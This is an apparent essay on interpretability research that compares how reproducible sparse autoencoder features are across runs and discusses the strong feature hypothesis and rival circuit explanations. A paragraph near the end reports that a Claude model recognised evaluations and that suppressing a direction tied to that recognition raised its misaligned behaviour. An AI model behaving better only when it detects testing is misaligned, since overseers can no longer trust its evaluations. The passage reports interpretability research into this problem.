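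Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired up the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if their input directions and their output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

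Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses interpretable features that another run would find. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Overlap was also higher with the original SAE design, which penalizes the sum of the activations instead of keeping only the k largest.

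These percentages vary widely between studies. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that SAEs for Gemma and Llama models shared between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of other runs. The studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so a single overlap figure means little.

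Gerasimov and colleagues also report results by feature, which are more useful than the average. A large group of features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also activated less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and parts of words. An explanation built from the stable features would keep most of what matters to the model's output, at least in this layer of an old, small model.

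Together, the unstable features also span much the same part of the activation space in each run. This can happen even in a plane, where we can reach any point by combining at most two of three directions that are 120 degrees apart. If we turn all three by 60 degrees, we can still reach every point this way. But each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so the usual test would find no shared features. A claim that the model uses this plane would still hold after we retrained the dictionary, but a claim about one of the three directions would not.

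### Dictionaries for models that know nothing

A dictionary could also be stable because it describes the text instead of the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to judge which tokens activate that feature. The scores for the random models were often close to those for the trained ones, especially for larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

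An SAE may find features in a random network because the network still gives the same word the same vector and can preserve sparse structure in its input. If x = Dz, where z has few active entries, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are still active, so an SAE can find them.

Some researchers blamed the scoring method for this result. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* pointed out that single-word features are the easiest to describe, and that SAEs trained on random models mainly find such features. In 2023, Anthropic had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model and found single-word features, along with others that made little sense. But another commenter was not surprised by the result and thought SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

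Heap and colleagues' own measurements support the first reply. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but in random models they stay tied to one or a few. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights, but caution that board games differ greatly from language. Their results undermine the inference from "this feature has a good description" to "the model learned this feature", but they never claimed that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

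Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In one version, each feature's output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A cosine of 0.8 is a fairly loose constraint, but dictionaries with completely fixed random directions also stayed competitive.

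### The strong feature hypothesis

Dictionaries would fail to converge if models had no complete list of features to find. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that they probably have no such list. He separates the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. He thinks the evidence for the weak claim is good. The swap of Texas for California supports the weak claim, but no number of such successes establishes the strong one.

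Many researchers also assume that each direction has a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts in the way this requires. For example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept from "dog" or a variety of it. Even a well-defined unit may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a similar unit, nobody could label it from the texts that activate it.

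His most radical argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. A chess program might contain an explicit rule for how knights move, or it might have a collection of circuits that together produce legal knight moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason need not exist in any one place in the program. Smith uses the example to show that such knowledge is possible, though he would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights.

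If he's right, researchers can't make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one, because the dangerous behaviour might not correspond to any feature. They could still use features to find particular examples of worrying behaviour, which doesn't require a complete list.

In the comments on his essay, Smith added that the strong claim seems to imply a "ground truth" set of features on which a wide enough SAE should converge, and that he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Korznikov and colleagues later found some, using synthetic activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, though three other designs recovered almost none. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts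 in real text are, the top-k SAE recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent. All four still explained 71 per cent of the variance. SAEs can therefore miss a true set of features even when one exists, so their failure to converge on language models is only weak evidence for Smith's view.

### Many explanations of one small network

Explanations in terms of neurons need no dictionary, but they may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of a chosen kind. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

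Researchers studying a network that computes XOR first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then looked for logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found many circuits with perfect accuracy, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. They then started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, the highest possible, and each did so in several places in the network.

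An even smaller network shows how two interpretations can fit the same neurons. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1:

p = ReLU(a + b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = p − 2q

We can read p as "at least one input is true" and q as "both are true", so that the output means "p and not q". But p equals 1 only when exactly one input is true, so we can also say that p already contains the answer and the output copies it. Both readings fit all four possible inputs, but here an intervention can decide between them. If a and b are both 1 and we set q to 0, its value when both inputs are 0, the output rises from 0 to 2. The first reading predicts this change from false to true, while the second predicts no change. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, rival algorithms passed even this kind of test.

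XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could expose a wrong explanation. A language model has vastly more possible inputs, but it also has far more possible circuits, too many to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues looked only at groups of ordinary neurons, so their rival explanations of XOR don't depend on arbitrary recodings like those of Sutter and colleagues.

### What the architecture settles about neurons

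Neurons still avoid part of the problem, because everyone who uses Llama 3.1 8B gets the same 14,336 neurons in each layer, with the same weights. Tian and colleagues point out that neurons are parts of the model, whereas features are learned approximations of it. If a neuron is inactive on a text that fits its label, the label is wrong, but if a feature is inactive on such a text, either the label or the feature may be wrong. Retraining a dictionary doesn't change the neurons, and the transcoder features that reappear most reliably across seeds are those that copy neurons.

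The architecture supplies a fixed list of neurons, and they have the advantage of a privileged basis. But researchers still decide which neurons to include in an explanation, how to group them and what to call them. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of 257 neurons by hand to explain the answer "Austin", and someone else could have picked others. Cammarata and Nanda can disagree about whether the same neuron has one meaning. A fixed list can also consist of poor units, as the coordinates of the residual stream do.

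### Making dictionaries repeatable

One response to the sceptics is to build dictionaries that come out the same every time. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and feature activations, apart from the features' order and sign.

A stable dictionary provably doesn't determine which concepts an encoder will find in a layer's activations. In a layer with four neurons and six concepts, for example, two encoders could reconstruct the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) equally well from different pairs of concepts in the same dictionary.

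Nelson and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the dictionary D:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The condition has to hold for every set of activations z, positive or negative, that uses only features active on at least one of two observed inputs. The smaller δ is, the closer those features are to being at right angles. In the example, let z be 1 for the concepts on (1,2) and (3,4) and −1 for those on (1,3) and (2,4). Then Dz = 0 although ‖z‖² = 4, so the condition fails for every δ below 1. If only one concept occurs at a time, z involves at most two features, and δ = 0.5 is enough (with directions of length one). The condition therefore depends on the text as well as the dictionary, and researchers can measure it in a trained SAE.

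The new design also lets activations be negative, so that one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. It reconstructs activations better than an ordinary top-k SAE and is more stable from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues used a simpler method. They pooled features from several runs and started a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE was stable and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

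Repeatability is only a minimum requirement, as Nelson and colleagues say, because nobody can compare a dictionary with a language model's true concepts. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, also gives the same answer every time (unless two directions tie), but its directions aren't necessarily the model's units.

### Several useful descriptions

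The other response is to stop looking for one right set. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar position after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it had measured progress by reconstruction and sparsity, but that better scores on these taught it little about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from tasks with a clear result. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team now recommends testing each method on a task where success would be real progress, and starting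 with the simplest method.

Their main example doesn't require a complete dictionary of features. Anthropic's tests in 2025 found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This result didn't depend on whether the direction belonged to a unique set of features. One commenter objected that researchers who choose projects by expected payoff will miss important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

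Even if the pragmatic position is right, experiments can show which dictionary better explains a particular effect. In the coloured shapes example, if a later neuron responds to blue things of any shape, the six-feature dictionary has one feature for the cause, "blue", while the nine-feature dictionary splits it into three needlessly specific causes, like "scarlet" in the case of Yablo's pigeon. If the later neuron responds only to blue squares, the nine-feature dictionary has a single feature for the cause. A researcher can tell which is true by changing colour and shape separately, and the answer may differ between later neurons.
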